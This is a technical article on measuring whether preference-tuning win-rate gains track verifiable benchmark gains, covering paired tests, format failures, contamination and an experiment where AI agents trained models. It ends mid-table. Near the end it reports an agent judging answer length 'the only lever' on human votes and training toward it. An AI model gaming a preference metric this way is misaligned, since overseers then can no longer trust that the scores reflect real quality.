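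Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions helps because an easy set of questions raises both scores. The uncertainty in the gain then depends on how much the change varies from question to question. If the changes in success rate have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change over 30 questions has a standard error of 3.7 points, so a gain of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. With only one answer per question, the smallest gain that is significant at the usual 5% level is 20 points, with six of the 30 questions newly right and none newly wrong.

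### Counting the answers that changed

Larger tests make it possible to detect smaller differences. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. Suppose the tuned checkpoint solves 60 problems that the SFT checkpoint missed, but misses 90 that the SFT checkpoint solved. The net loss is 30 problems, or 2.3 percentage points.

If tuning had made no difference to accuracy, each of the 150 changed answers would have been equally likely to go either way. *McNemar's test* compares the actual split with that expectation. With $b$ answers newly right and $c$ newly wrong,

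$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{150}} \approx 2.4$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the loss is probably real. The 95% interval for the change is −4.1 to −0.5 points, calculated with the earlier formula for changed verdicts against an anchor.

An interval computed from only the two overall scores, say 60.0% and 57.7%, would run from −6.0 to 1.5 points, so the loss could be mistaken for noise.

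Small losses are hard to detect even with a paired test. If about 11% of answers change, as in this example, a developer needs about 9,000 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions, but few mathematics or coding tests are nearly that large. A developer can pool several of them, or should otherwise report that "no significant change" on GSM8K is compatible with a loss of a point or two.

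Running the SFT checkpoint twice with different random seeds also helps estimate sampling noise. If 140 answers change between the two runs, most of the 150 changes after tuning are probably noise, and averaging several answers per problem would give a more precise comparison.

### Lost skill or lost format

McNemar's test can show that a score fell, but not why. The tuned checkpoint may have become worse at arithmetic, or it may have stopped writing its answers in a format the scoring program can parse.

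*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests Selective DPO, a version of DPO that trains only on the preference pairs that are easiest for the model to learn. Training an SFT checkpoint of Mistral-7B this way, on the easiest half of a common preference dataset, raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 6.2% to 28.9% but lowered its GSM8K score from 40.7% to 14.5%. Ordinary DPO changed both less, giving a win rate of 12.5% and a GSM8K score of 30.4%.

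Taken at face value, this is a very large divergence. Gao and colleagues give two explanations. One is that Selective DPO leaves out difficult pairs, and mathematical examples tend to be difficult, so the model got worse at mathematics. The other is that GSM8K's scorer looks for the number after a row of hash signs, and the tuned model often gave the correct answer in a conversational style instead. They don't say how many of the lost points each explanation accounts for.

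Training on the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought the GSM8K score back up to 28.6%. The extra pairs could have restored the model's mathematical ability, its answer format or both, so this result doesn't explain the earlier drop either. On the three other models tested, Selective DPO changed the GSM8K score by less than 2 points from the SFT checkpoint.

Re-marking the saved answers would have separated the two explanations with little extra work. The developer could score both checkpoints again with a more tolerant program, such as one that accepts the last number in the answer wherever it appears. A language model could also copy out each final answer, without seeing the reference answer, which might influence what it copies. If the tuned checkpoint's loss disappears under the tolerant scorer, the problem was format, but if the loss stays the same size, the model is getting more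 answers wrong.

Tolerant scorers also make mistakes. A scorer that takes the last number in an answer may take one from a closing remark, and a model that lists two possible answers may get credit for one of them. So someone should read a sample of the cases where the two scorers disagree. With only 150 changed answers, as in the GSM8K example, a person could read them all.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues includes a more extreme case. GPQA Diamond requires answers to end with a line of the form "Answer: X". One of their ten models, trained by an AI agent running on Step 5 Preview, omitted this line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below random guessing.

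A second model, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, started omitting the line after a further round of training. Its GPQA score fell from 48.3% to 4.7%, while its human rating rose by 68 points relative to a fixed reference model. Huang and colleagues reported the official scores and did not re-mark the answers, but their counts allow a rough check:

| Model | Answers with the required line | Official score | Share right among those answers |
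|---|---|---|---|
| Step-trained, first round | 80 of 1,584 | 2.3% | about 45% |
| MiniMax-trained, first round | 1,504 of 1,584 | 48.3% | about 51% |
| MiniMax-trained, second round | 149 of 1,584 | 4.7% | about 50% |

The MiniMax-trained model did about equally well in both rounds when the scorer could read its answer. This suggests that it lost little or no scientific knowledge, but the 149 readable answers may have been to easier questions. Only re-marking the other 1,435 answers would settle whether it lost any.

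Format can also create false gains. A model trained by GLM-5.3 omitted the required prefix from 400 of 485 answers on a long-document test and scored 2.6. After the next round of training, it scored 17.4. If it had just learned to write the prefix, most of that gain would not reflect better reading of long documents.

A format failure may still matter to customers. If a company's software expects "Answer: X" and the model stops writing it, the software breaks. It makes sense to report both the strict score and the tolerant one, since format failures and wrong answers need different fixes.

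### Settings to hold fixed

Many recent models can reason at length before answering or answer directly, and this choice can affect scores more than preference tuning does. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports that turning reasoning on raises Qwen3-32B's score from 31.0% to 81.4% on AIME 2024, but only from 92.8% to 93.8% on Arena-Hard. A developer who tested an old checkpoint with reasoning off and a new one with it on could see a gain of about 50 points in mathematics from the change of mode alone, with almost no change in win rate, and might conclude that win rate and mathematical accuracy are unrelated.

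The effect of turning reasoning on depends on the test. Huang and colleagues found that it raised the GPQA Diamond score of NVIDIA's tuned model from 66.0% to 75.3%. On IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose from 33.3% to 74.7%.

The *token budget*, the maximum length of an answer including any reasoning, also has to stay the same. The Qwen team allows 32,768 tokens on most tests and 38,912 on AIME. An answer that reaches the limit usually has no final line, so the scorer marks it wrong. Preference tuning often makes answers longer, so under a tight limit the tuned checkpoint would lose points for length alone. One model in Huang and colleagues' experiment, trained by Muse Spark 1.3, hit a limit of 65,536 tokens in 19.2% of its answers. It had the best AIME score of the ten models but scored only 10.3% on GPQA Diamond, where it missed many questions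 because it never finished reasoning.

A developer who wants to know whether win-rate gains and verifiable gains go together should measure both with the same reasoning mode and a similar token budget. Huang and colleagues capped each answer at 2,048 new tokens when they collected human votes, far fewer than the benchmarks allowed, so the voters and the scoring programs judged answers that the same weights had produced under very different conditions.

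The wording of the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also need to match. For its LiveCodeBench runs with reasoning on, the Qwen team removed an instruction to return only the program. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. When the model works as an agent, the *scaffold*, the software that lets it open files and run commands, also matters. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

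### Contaminated and worn-out tests

*Contamination* means that the training data contains test questions or their answers. If the contamination is in the base model's training data, both checkpoints benefit, and some of the effect cancels in the comparison. Contamination in the preference-tuning data is more serious because only the later checkpoint was trained on that data, so the developer may mistake memorization for improvement.

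This happens easily, because public training sets share sources with the tests. Huang and colleagues searched 37 million training records for runs of eight words that also appeared in their benchmarks. They found 189 of the MMLU-Pro questions and the first problem of AIME 2026, which had been in a public dataset with a worked solution since 2024. That problem could add at most 3.3 points to an AIME score. Two of the AI agents in the experiment had found and removed test questions from their own training data, and one of them retrained from the base model both times it found some. A search for matching words is a sensible minimum, though it would miss reworded or translated questions.

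Tests also become less useful for measuring gains as models improve. One of Qwen's base models already scores 94.4% on GSM8K, which leaves only about 74 problems where it could improve, and some of those may have wrong reference answers.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix the code, and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain noted that the benchmark concentrates on simple bug fixes in familiar projects and rated its contamination risk as high. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped relying on the benchmark, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed".

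OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and much of the remaining gap to 100% may have come from these faulty tests. A model could also narrow that gap by remembering the published fixes, which would pass even the faulty tests.

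OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI has since found serious flaws there too, in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, such as tests that require one particular way of writing the code. These tests are especially a problem when comparing checkpoints from one lineage, because a checkpoint may fail them just because its coding style has changed.

Recent questions are the best protection against contamination, provided they appeared after the developer collected the training data for both checkpoints. LiveCodeBench releases dated sets of programming problems, and AIME has a new exam every year. But new tests are often small, so a developer may have to choose between a noisy result from 30 new questions and a pool of 1,319 old ones that the model may have seen. It is usually worth running both. If the tuned checkpoint gains on the old test but not on the new one,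 contamination is one possible reason, and the developer should search the tuning data for the test questions before counting the gain.

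## How to test whether one gain predicts the other

To find out whether one gain predicts the other, a developer needs to measure both gains on several checkpoints tuned from the same model. Measuring them for only one pair of checkpoints doesn't show whether they are connected. If preference tuning raised a model's win rate by 5 points and lowered its GSM8K score by 2.3, tuning the same model another way might have raised both.

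### The test

The developer tunes one starting model in several ways, for instance with different methods or different preference data. Then they measure the win rate $W$ and a verifiable score $V$ for the starting model (checkpoint 0) and for each tuned checkpoint $i$, and subtract:

$$\Delta W_i = W_i - W_0 \qquad \Delta V_i = V_i - V_0$$

Two figures summarise the result. *Sign agreement* is the share of checkpoints for which both changes go in the same direction. The *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether checkpoints with larger win-rate gains also have larger verifiable gains:

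$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta W_i - \overline{\Delta W})(\Delta V_i - \overline{\Delta V})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\Delta W_i - \overline{\Delta W})^2 \, \sum_i (\Delta V_i - \overline{\Delta V})^2}}$$

Reporting both the correlation and the sign agreement is important because they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose four checkpoints gain 2, 4, 6 and 8 points of win rate, and their mathematics scores change by −4, −3, −2 and −1 points. The correlation is 1, but the sign agreement is zero because every checkpoint got worse at mathematics.

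An error in measuring the starting model also affects the two figures differently. If that model scored too high on the mathematics test by chance, every $\Delta V_i$ is too low by the same amount. This can flip many of the signs but leaves the correlation unchanged.

Separately trained checkpoints are better evidence than checkpoints saved during one training run, because two scores that both change steadily during a run will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

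### Unrelated models

Correlating the columns of a public leaderboard can't replace this training, because strong models tend to be strong at everything. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well language models simulate human behaviour. Across models, its scores correlate at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and at 0.71 with Chatbot Arena ratings. The correlation with MMLU-Pro doesn't show that training a model on exam questions would make it better at simulating people.

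*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how much of the correlation between tasks comes from general ability. Across 45 models, the average correlation between two of its tasks was 0.66. It fell to 0.09 after adjusting for each model's average on the remaining tasks. Comparing checkpoints from one lineage removes most of this problem.

### Pooling lineages

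Pooling checkpoints from several lineages into one calculation can reverse the sign of the correlation, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. For example, *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a model that has learned to find names in one African language does better in a second language when it represents the two languages similarly. The correlations within each of three models were positive, at 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60. Pooling all 396 results gave −0.18, because the model with the highest similarity figures also had the lowest accuracy overall.

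Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a remedy for psychologists who measure the same people several times. Treating each lineage $l$ as a person, it compares every checkpoint with its own lineage's average:

$$r_{rm} = \frac{\sum_l \sum_i (W_{li} - \overline{W}_l)(V_{li} - \overline{V}_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_i (W_{li} - \overline{W}_l)^2 \, \sum_l \sum_i (V_{li} - \overline{V}_l)^2}}$$

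Subtracting each starting model's scores does not change $r_{rm}$, because it shifts each lineage by a constant. The method fits one slope to all lineages, so $r_{rm}$ can be near zero if the link is positive in one lineage and negative in another. The developer should therefore also report each lineage separately.

### Noise

Random error in either measurement pulls a correlation towards zero, on average. The size of the effect depends on each measurement's *reliability*, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between checkpoints:

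$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_W \times R_V}$$

*Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives the example of two psychological tests with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. An observed correlation of 0.50 between them implies a true correlation of $0.50/\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.70}$, or 0.67. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, correlations between tasks also shrank on average in real data when researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from people's results on cognitive tasks.

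Gains are often much less reliable than the scores they come from. If the scores before and after tuning have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$ and correlate at $\rho$, and the two sets of scores are equally spread out, the reliability of the gain is

$$R_\Delta = \frac{R_1 + R_2 - 2\rho}{2 - 2\rho}$$

*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* uses this formula to explain when the difference between two reliable measurements is unreliable. If the before and after scores each have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.90, the gain has a reliability of only 0.50. If both the win-rate gain and the gain on verifiable tasks were that unreliable, a true correlation of −0.80 between them would appear as −0.40.

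This formula suits a comparison across many starting models. When all the checkpoints share one starting model, the relevant quantity is how much the tuned checkpoints differ from each other relative to the noise in their scores.

### Too few checkpoints

Small samples produce large correlations by accident. If two gains have no connection at all, a developer will still see a correlation beyond a certain size one time in twenty:

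| Checkpoints | Correlation that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.88 |
| 9 | ±0.67 |
| 10 | ±0.63 |
| 20 | ±0.44 |

With ten checkpoints, a correlation with an absolute value below about 0.63 could easily be due to chance. Testing many tasks makes a false positive more likely. With ten independent tasks and no real link in any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one correlation passes the threshold.

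A small correlation from a few models is also weak evidence that no link exists. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.19 between changes in benchmark progress and human ratings for ten models, but the 95% interval is roughly −0.7 to 0.5.

### Nine tuning methods on four starting models

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) published enough results in *SimPO* to run the whole test. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. They compared it with eight other methods, including DPO, by applying all nine to four starting models. They made two of these models by fine-tuning the base models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on example conversations. The other two were the Instruct versions of the same models, which may already have had some preference tuning.

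That gives 36 tuned checkpoints in four lineages. Meng and colleagues report the scores but don't calculate correlations between the gains. All 36 checkpoints gained between 0.9 and 18.7 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, 29 of the 36 lost points, so the sign agreement is 7 out of 36.

| Starting model | Average win-rate gain | Average GSM8K change | Checkpoints that lost on GSM8K | Correlation of gains (95% interval) |
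|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 8.5 | −10.4 | 9 of 9 | −0.91 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 8.3 | −2.3 | 9 of 9 | −0.66 (−0.92 to 0.01) |
| Llama-3-Base | 8.7 | −6.2 | 6 of 9 | −0.56 (−0.89 to 0.17) |
| Mistral-Base | 5.6 | −1.3 | 5 of 9 | −0.19 (−0.76 to 0.54) |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ to $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$. The standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.41 for nine checkpoints. For Llama-3-Instruct, $z$ is −1.54, with an interval from −2.34 to −0.74. Converting the ends back gives an interval for $r$ from −0.98 to −0.63.

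So in the Llama-3-Instruct lineage, the methods that raised the win rate most clearly tended to do the most damage on GSM8K. The other three correlations are also negative, but their intervals include zero. (Two of the paper's tables disagree about the win rates of three Llama-3-Base checkpoints. Using the other version changes −0.56 to −0.57.)

One unusual run can greatly change a correlation based on nine points. On Mistral-Base, leaving out the method RRHF, which scored only 4.8% on GSM8K, changes the correlation from −0.19 to −0.54. On Llama-3-Base, leaving out the method IPO changes it from −0.56 to −0.89. Dropping awkward runs after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but the size of these changes is a good reason not to make much of the differences between these lineages.

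The Mistral-Instruct losses also need some caution. DPO lost 0.16 points there, or two problems out of 1,319, yet this counts as a disagreement in sign just as much as the 24.8 points that R-DPO, a length-penalised version of DPO, lost on Llama-3-Instruct. If the Mistral-Instruct starting model had scored two points lower, five of the nine losses would have been gains, but the correlation would still be −0.66.

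Correcting that correlation of −0.66 for noise gives about −1.3, which is impossible. The nine GSM8K scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and a single score has a standard error of 1.3. Taken at face value, these figures imply a reliability of about 0.32 for GSM8K, and the same calculation gives 0.84 for the win rate. But the standard errors exaggerate the noise, because all nine checkpoints answered the same questions, and −0.66 is itself a rough estimate.

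Pooling all 36 checkpoints produces Simpson's paradox. Their win rates and GSM8K scores correlate at +0.49, because Llama-3-Instruct does better on both, but their gains correlate at −0.54. Repeated measures correlation, the method Bakdash and Marusich describe, gives −0.53, with an interval from −0.74 to −0.23. The common slope is about −1, so each extra point of win rate went with roughly one more point lost on GSM8K.

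That slope can change with the preference data. Meng and colleagues later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model choosing the preferred answers. All nine methods again lowered the GSM8K score, and the correlation was almost the same, at −0.89, so methods with higher win rates still usually lost more on GSM8K. With the better preference data, however, the average win-rate gain rose from 8.5 to 15.6 points, while the average GSM8K loss shrank from 10.4 to 7.9 points.

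### The answer depends on the task

The same 36 checkpoints give nearly the opposite result on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores rose for 33 of the 36, by as much as 16 points. The correlation between the win-rate gain and the TruthfulQA gain is positive in every lineage:

| Starting model | Correlation of win-rate and TruthfulQA gains (95% interval) |
|---|---|
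| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.90 (0.60 to 0.98) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.37 (−0.39 to 0.83) |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.39 (−0.37 to 0.84) |
| Mistral-Base | 0.25 (−0.49 to 0.79) |

Meng and colleagues call the improvement surprising and suggest that the preference data may contain examples that emphasise truthfulness. If so, a win-rate gain would go with better answers on whatever the preference data covers.

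Scores on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, fell by an average of only 0.3 points, and 32 of the 36 checkpoints stayed within one point of their starting model. A correlation calculated from changes this small would mostly reflect noise, but we can still conclude that these methods raised win rates a lot without adding or removing much knowledge of the kind MMLU tests.

Averaging across tasks would have hidden most of the change in individual scores. SimPO tuning lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score by 18 points on GSM8K and raised it by 9 on TruthfulQA, but its average over the paper's six benchmarks fell by only 1.6.

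### A common cause

A correlation of −0.91 could arise even if a higher win rate doesn't make a model worse at arithmetic. Some methods change the model more than others, and a bigger change could separately raise the win rate and hurt math performance. If distance from the starting model correlated at 0.9 with the win rate and at −0.9 with GSM8K, that alone would produce a correlation of $0.9 \times -0.9 = -0.81$ between the win rate and GSM8K.

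There is good evidence that distance matters for how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They measured distance by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Distance on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot, and for 96% in a toy experiment with a small image classifier. These models learned from example answers or from rewards for correct ones, so the result applies to preference tuning only by analogy.

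There is less evidence for win rates. In experiments with DPO and SimPO on Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues varied $\beta$, the setting that controls how far training may move the model. Smaller values moved the model further and could raise its win rate. But they mention that a large $\beta$ sometimes worked better on Llama-3-Instruct, so moving the model further doesn't always help.

The pattern within the Llama-3-Instruct lineage fits a common cause fairly well. Four of the nine methods (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) include a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, as SFT does. They gained 0.9 to 5.3 points of win rate and lost 1.3 to 4.1 on GSM8K. The five without such a term gained 7.1 to 18.7 and lost 10.5 to 24.8. Much of the −0.91 correlation therefore comes from the gap between these two groups. Among the five alone, the correlation is −0.73, which could easily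 arise by chance with so few points. A version of SimPO with an added SFT term also had a lower win rate and did better at mathematics than SimPO without it.

A link that depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point may also change during training. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tracked a small model's win rate and ranking accuracy through DPO training. Ranking accuracy is how often the model gives the preferred answer in a training pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Both measures rose at first, but once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell. Neither is a score on tasks with verifiable answers, but a developer who tested only early checkpoints would have wrongly expected the two to keep rising together.

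An evaluator can check for a common cause by recording each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model along with its scores, then comparing checkpoints with similar divergence. If the negative link between the two gains disappears, the win rate was only a proxy for how much the model had changed. The win rate could still serve as a warning sign, though probably not for a method that raises it in some other way.

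### Thirty-six checkpoints, four lineages

The checkpoints aren't independent, so treating each one as a separate coin flip greatly overstates the evidence. On that assumption, a split as uneven as 29 losses to 7 gains would happen about once in 3,200 tries. But all nine checkpoints in a lineage share a starting model, so one unusual starting score affects them all. They were also trained on the same prompts and scored with the same test questions and the same judge. Some of the methods are near-copies of each other. DPO and R-DPO, for example, had win rates within one point of each other in three of the four lineages.

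It is safer to count each lineage as one observation. The average GSM8K change and the correlation were both negative in all four lineages. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all four would match one time in eight. Even four overstates the number of independent observations, because the lineages come from only two base models. The interval of −0.74 to −0.23 for the combined correlation is too narrow for the same reason.

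Adding more starting models would show more about whether the link generalises than adding more methods would. A developer who can afford 36 training runs would learn more from trying three methods on each of twelve starting models than from trying nine methods on each of four.

### The released checkpoints, tested again

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, put eight of the released Llama-3-Base checkpoints through Arena-Hard again. OpenAI had retired the original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, so they used GPT-4.1. The results were very different:

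| | Original judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's score | 3.3% | 26.4% |
| Range of the eight tuned checkpoints | 10.3% to 23.4% | 7.7% to 22.4% |
| Sign agreement with GSM8K | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Correlation with GSM8K gain | −0.78 | −0.17 |

Every win-rate gain became a loss, even though the checkpoints were the same. Qu and colleagues warn that scores under the new judge may not be comparable with the old ones. They saw gains for most methods on AlpacaEval 2, so the finding that all 36 gained applies to AlpacaEval 2 and its judge. The correlations in the SimPO data may also depend on the choice of benchmark and judge.

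Qu and colleagues then followed the SimPO recipe themselves, with eleven methods on each of two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. TruthfulQA rose for 20 of the 22 checkpoints, much as before. GSM8K did not repeat its fall:

| Starting model | Checkpoints that gained on GSM8K | Correlation of win-rate and GSM8K gains (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 | 0.31 (−0.36 to 0.77) |
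| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 11 | 0.80 (0.37 to 0.94) |

The strong positive correlation for Qwen3-8B depends on two methods, ORPO and SLiC-HF, which had the lowest win rates and the lowest GSM8K scores. Without them, the correlation is 0.31. ORPO lost 14.7 points on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, though it had raised GSM8K in both of the earlier lineages that began from a base model.

The Llama-3-8B results are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones because the base model, the preference data and most of the methods were the same. SimPO tuning lowered the GSM8K score from 46.3% to 31.5% in the original experiment but raised it from 49.2% to 52.5% in the new one.

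Differences in training settings could explain some of this, but how each team ran GSM8K may matter as much. Meng and colleagues list a mismatched chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, as one possible reason for their losses, and format failure could have added to them. Qu and colleagues report that they also tested the released SimPO checkpoints with their own benchmark set-up and got "highly similar results", but they don't give the figures. If they mean that the released checkpoints kept their GSM8K accuracy as well as their own did, then much of the original loss came from the test set-up, and the −0.91 may partly measure how far each method changed how the model writes its answers. Publishing the saved answers from both set-ups would settle whether the test set-up caused the loss.

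## What controlled experiments have found

The win rates in the SimPO data came from LLM judges, and the GSM8K results seem to have depended on who ran the test. RSI Arena, an experiment that Huang and colleagues ran in September and October 2026, used blind votes from people instead. It also put every model through the same benchmarks twice, before and after a further round of training, which makes it one of the most direct tests so far of whether human preference gains and benchmark gains go together. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI systems that build better AI systems.)

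### Ten assistants from one base model

Ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, tried to train the same NVIDIA base model of about 30 billion parameters into a good assistant. Each had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls. The agents picked the data, wrote the training code and chose which checkpoint to submit. Their instructions did not name a benchmark. All ten started with SFT on public data, and six then did preference tuning with DPO or a similar method.

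Huang and colleagues then ran the ten models through 20 benchmarks and opened a voting site modelled on Chatbot Arena, at a research conference in San Francisco and online. The ratings use 795 votes. For the benchmarks, they measured how far each model had come from the base model towards NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own tuned version of the same base:

$$\text{progress} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{base score}}{\text{Instruct score} - \text{base score}}$$

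A model's overall *benchmark progress* is the median of this figure over the 12 benchmarks where NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained did best, at 76%, and the one that Step 5 Preview trained did worst, at 32%.

For the second round, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, with both answers and the vote. It had three more days and 500 GPU-hours to improve the model. A second voting site then collected 1,096 usable votes on the new versions. NVIDIA Instruct was unchanged in both rounds, so a model's human gain is the change in its rating gap to NVIDIA Instruct, after style control.

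### Levels and gains in RSI Arena

After the first round, benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73. Between the rounds, eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in human ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. Median benchmark progress changed by 2 points. The changes in human ratings and benchmark progress had a rank correlation of −0.19 and went in the same direction for five of the ten models.

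The table breaks this down by test. The first column compares scores with unadjusted human ratings after the first round, and the other two compare the changes between rounds. Huang and colleagues report most of the first column, and the rest can be calculated from their published scores. SciCode contains programming problems from scientific research, SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from many disciplines, and HMMT is a student mathematics tournament.

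| Test | Correlation of levels | Correlation of gains | Models with both changes in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (LLM judge) | 0.95 | 0.26 | 4 of 10 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (LLM judge) | 0.85 | 0.26 | 4 of 10 |
| SciCode | 0.82 | 0.05 | 5 of 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | −0.02 | 5 of 10 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.26 | 0.31 | 4 of 10 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.24 | −0.25 | 3 of 10 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 7 of 10 |
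| AIME 2026 | 0.10 | −0.24 | 1 of 10 (4 unchanged) |
| HMMT February 2026 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 5 of 10 |

With ten models, chance would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.65. Four of the level correlations exceed that threshold, but none of the gain correlations do. The largest gain correlation is 0.60, on LiveCodeBench, and one value that high isn't surprising across nine tests.

The top two rows, WildBench and Arena-Hard, suggest a reason for caution about the null result. Both benchmarks measure preference, and after the first round they ranked the models almost as people did. Yet gains on them predicted gains in human preference almost as poorly as gains on the exams did, so the weak relationship isn't specific to verifiable tasks. The second round probably changed most models too little for any benchmark to show which ones people had come to like more. Eight of the ten moved by 4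 points or less in benchmark progress.

The 0.73 correlation also has a more favourable reading. All ten models came from one base, so subtracting the base model's scores leaves their order unchanged, and the correlation applies equally to their gains over the base. Over the first six days, when some agents improved the base model far more than others, the models that gained more on benchmarks tended to be better liked. No such link appeared over the next three days, when the changes were small.

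Even so, the 0.73 correlation probably overstates the link with correct answers. Three of the 12 benchmarks behind it use an LLM judge. The three lowest-rated models also had the three lowest GPQA scores, but two of those scores were low mostly because the answers lacked the required last line. Voters may have disliked the same unfinished answers that the scorer couldn't read. The median length of a model's answers also correlated with its human rating, at 0.78, slightly more strongly than benchmark progress did.

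The −0.19 correlation is also sensitive to answer format. The MiniMax-trained model lost 18 points of benchmark progress, largely because it stopped ending its answers in the required way. Without that model, the correlation is −0.07. It is about 0.05 if each model is scored by its average change on the seven tests without an LLM judge, instead of its median over 12 benchmarks. All three correlations are close to zero.

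### A mathematician and a model of few words

The Muse-trained model got 66.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA Instruct with reasoning off, but voters ranked it eighth of ten. Its agent had trained it on long worked solutions, and its correct AIME answers used a median of 6,475 reasoning tokens. In 8.6% of its answers on the voting site, the model reached the 2,048-token limit before answering, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Only 12% of voters' questions were about mathematics. In the second round, its AIME score fell by 10 percentage points (three problems), while its human rating gap to NVIDIA Instruct narrowed by 60 points.

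The DeepSeek-trained model came last in the first round, with a median answer of only 61 tokens. Its agent then trained it on answers that voters had preferred and gave it a new system prompt, and its median answer grew to 508 tokens. The gap to NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207 points to 35 (from 386 to 81 without style control), the largest gain in human preference of the ten. The model's benchmark progress rose by only 4 points.

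Length clearly helped answers win votes. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model accordingly. But the DeepSeek-trained model also solved 21 more of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems than before and gained 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro, though it lost 2.7 on GPQA. An answer of 61 tokens leaves little room for working, so some of the extra length was probably useful rather than padding. The Step-trained model gained 98 points in human ratings while its answers stayed almost exactly the same length.

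The Astra-trained model's results show how much a conclusion can depend on the summary figure. Its benchmark progress rose by 11 points, more than any other model's, mainly because it followed precise instructions better on IFBench. On the seven tests in the table without an LLM judge, it improved on one, got worse on four and stayed level on two. Its human rating barely changed relative to NVIDIA Instruct's. With style control, the two models' ratings were level in both rounds, although after the first round the Astra-trained model scored 9% on HMMT and NVIDIA Instruct scored 48%.

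### Few votes and mixed training

The human gains are noisy. Judging from the published intervals, a typical gain has a standard error of nearly 70 rating points, so only the DeepSeek-trained model's gain of 172 is clearly different from zero. Most of that error comes from NVIDIA Instruct's rating, which every gain depends on and which had a 95% interval of 990 to 1,200 in the first round. If its true rating was 30 points below the estimate, only five models moved closer to its rating, not eight. That error wouldn't change the correlation, because it shifts all ten gains equally. But with only ten models, the interval around the correlation of −0.19 is wide enough to include a fairly strong link in either direction.

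The second round also didn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. According to the agents' own descriptions, four used the votes as preference pairs, four trained their models to imitate preferred answers, and GPT-6 Astra wrote corrected answers for its model to learn from. MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on its votes, so its lost benchmark points aren't evidence about the effect of training on votes. Both models that fell back in human ratings were among the four trained on preference pairs. Each agent ran only once, on one base model.

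### DPO and world knowledge

An older experiment isolates preference tuning much better, though it relies on an LLM judge. In 2024, Feuer and colleagues applied DPO with the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, to three SFT models, each trained on a different public dataset. They tested each model before and after DPO on Arena-Hard and on SOS-Bench, their compilation of existing tests with known answers.

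| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 |
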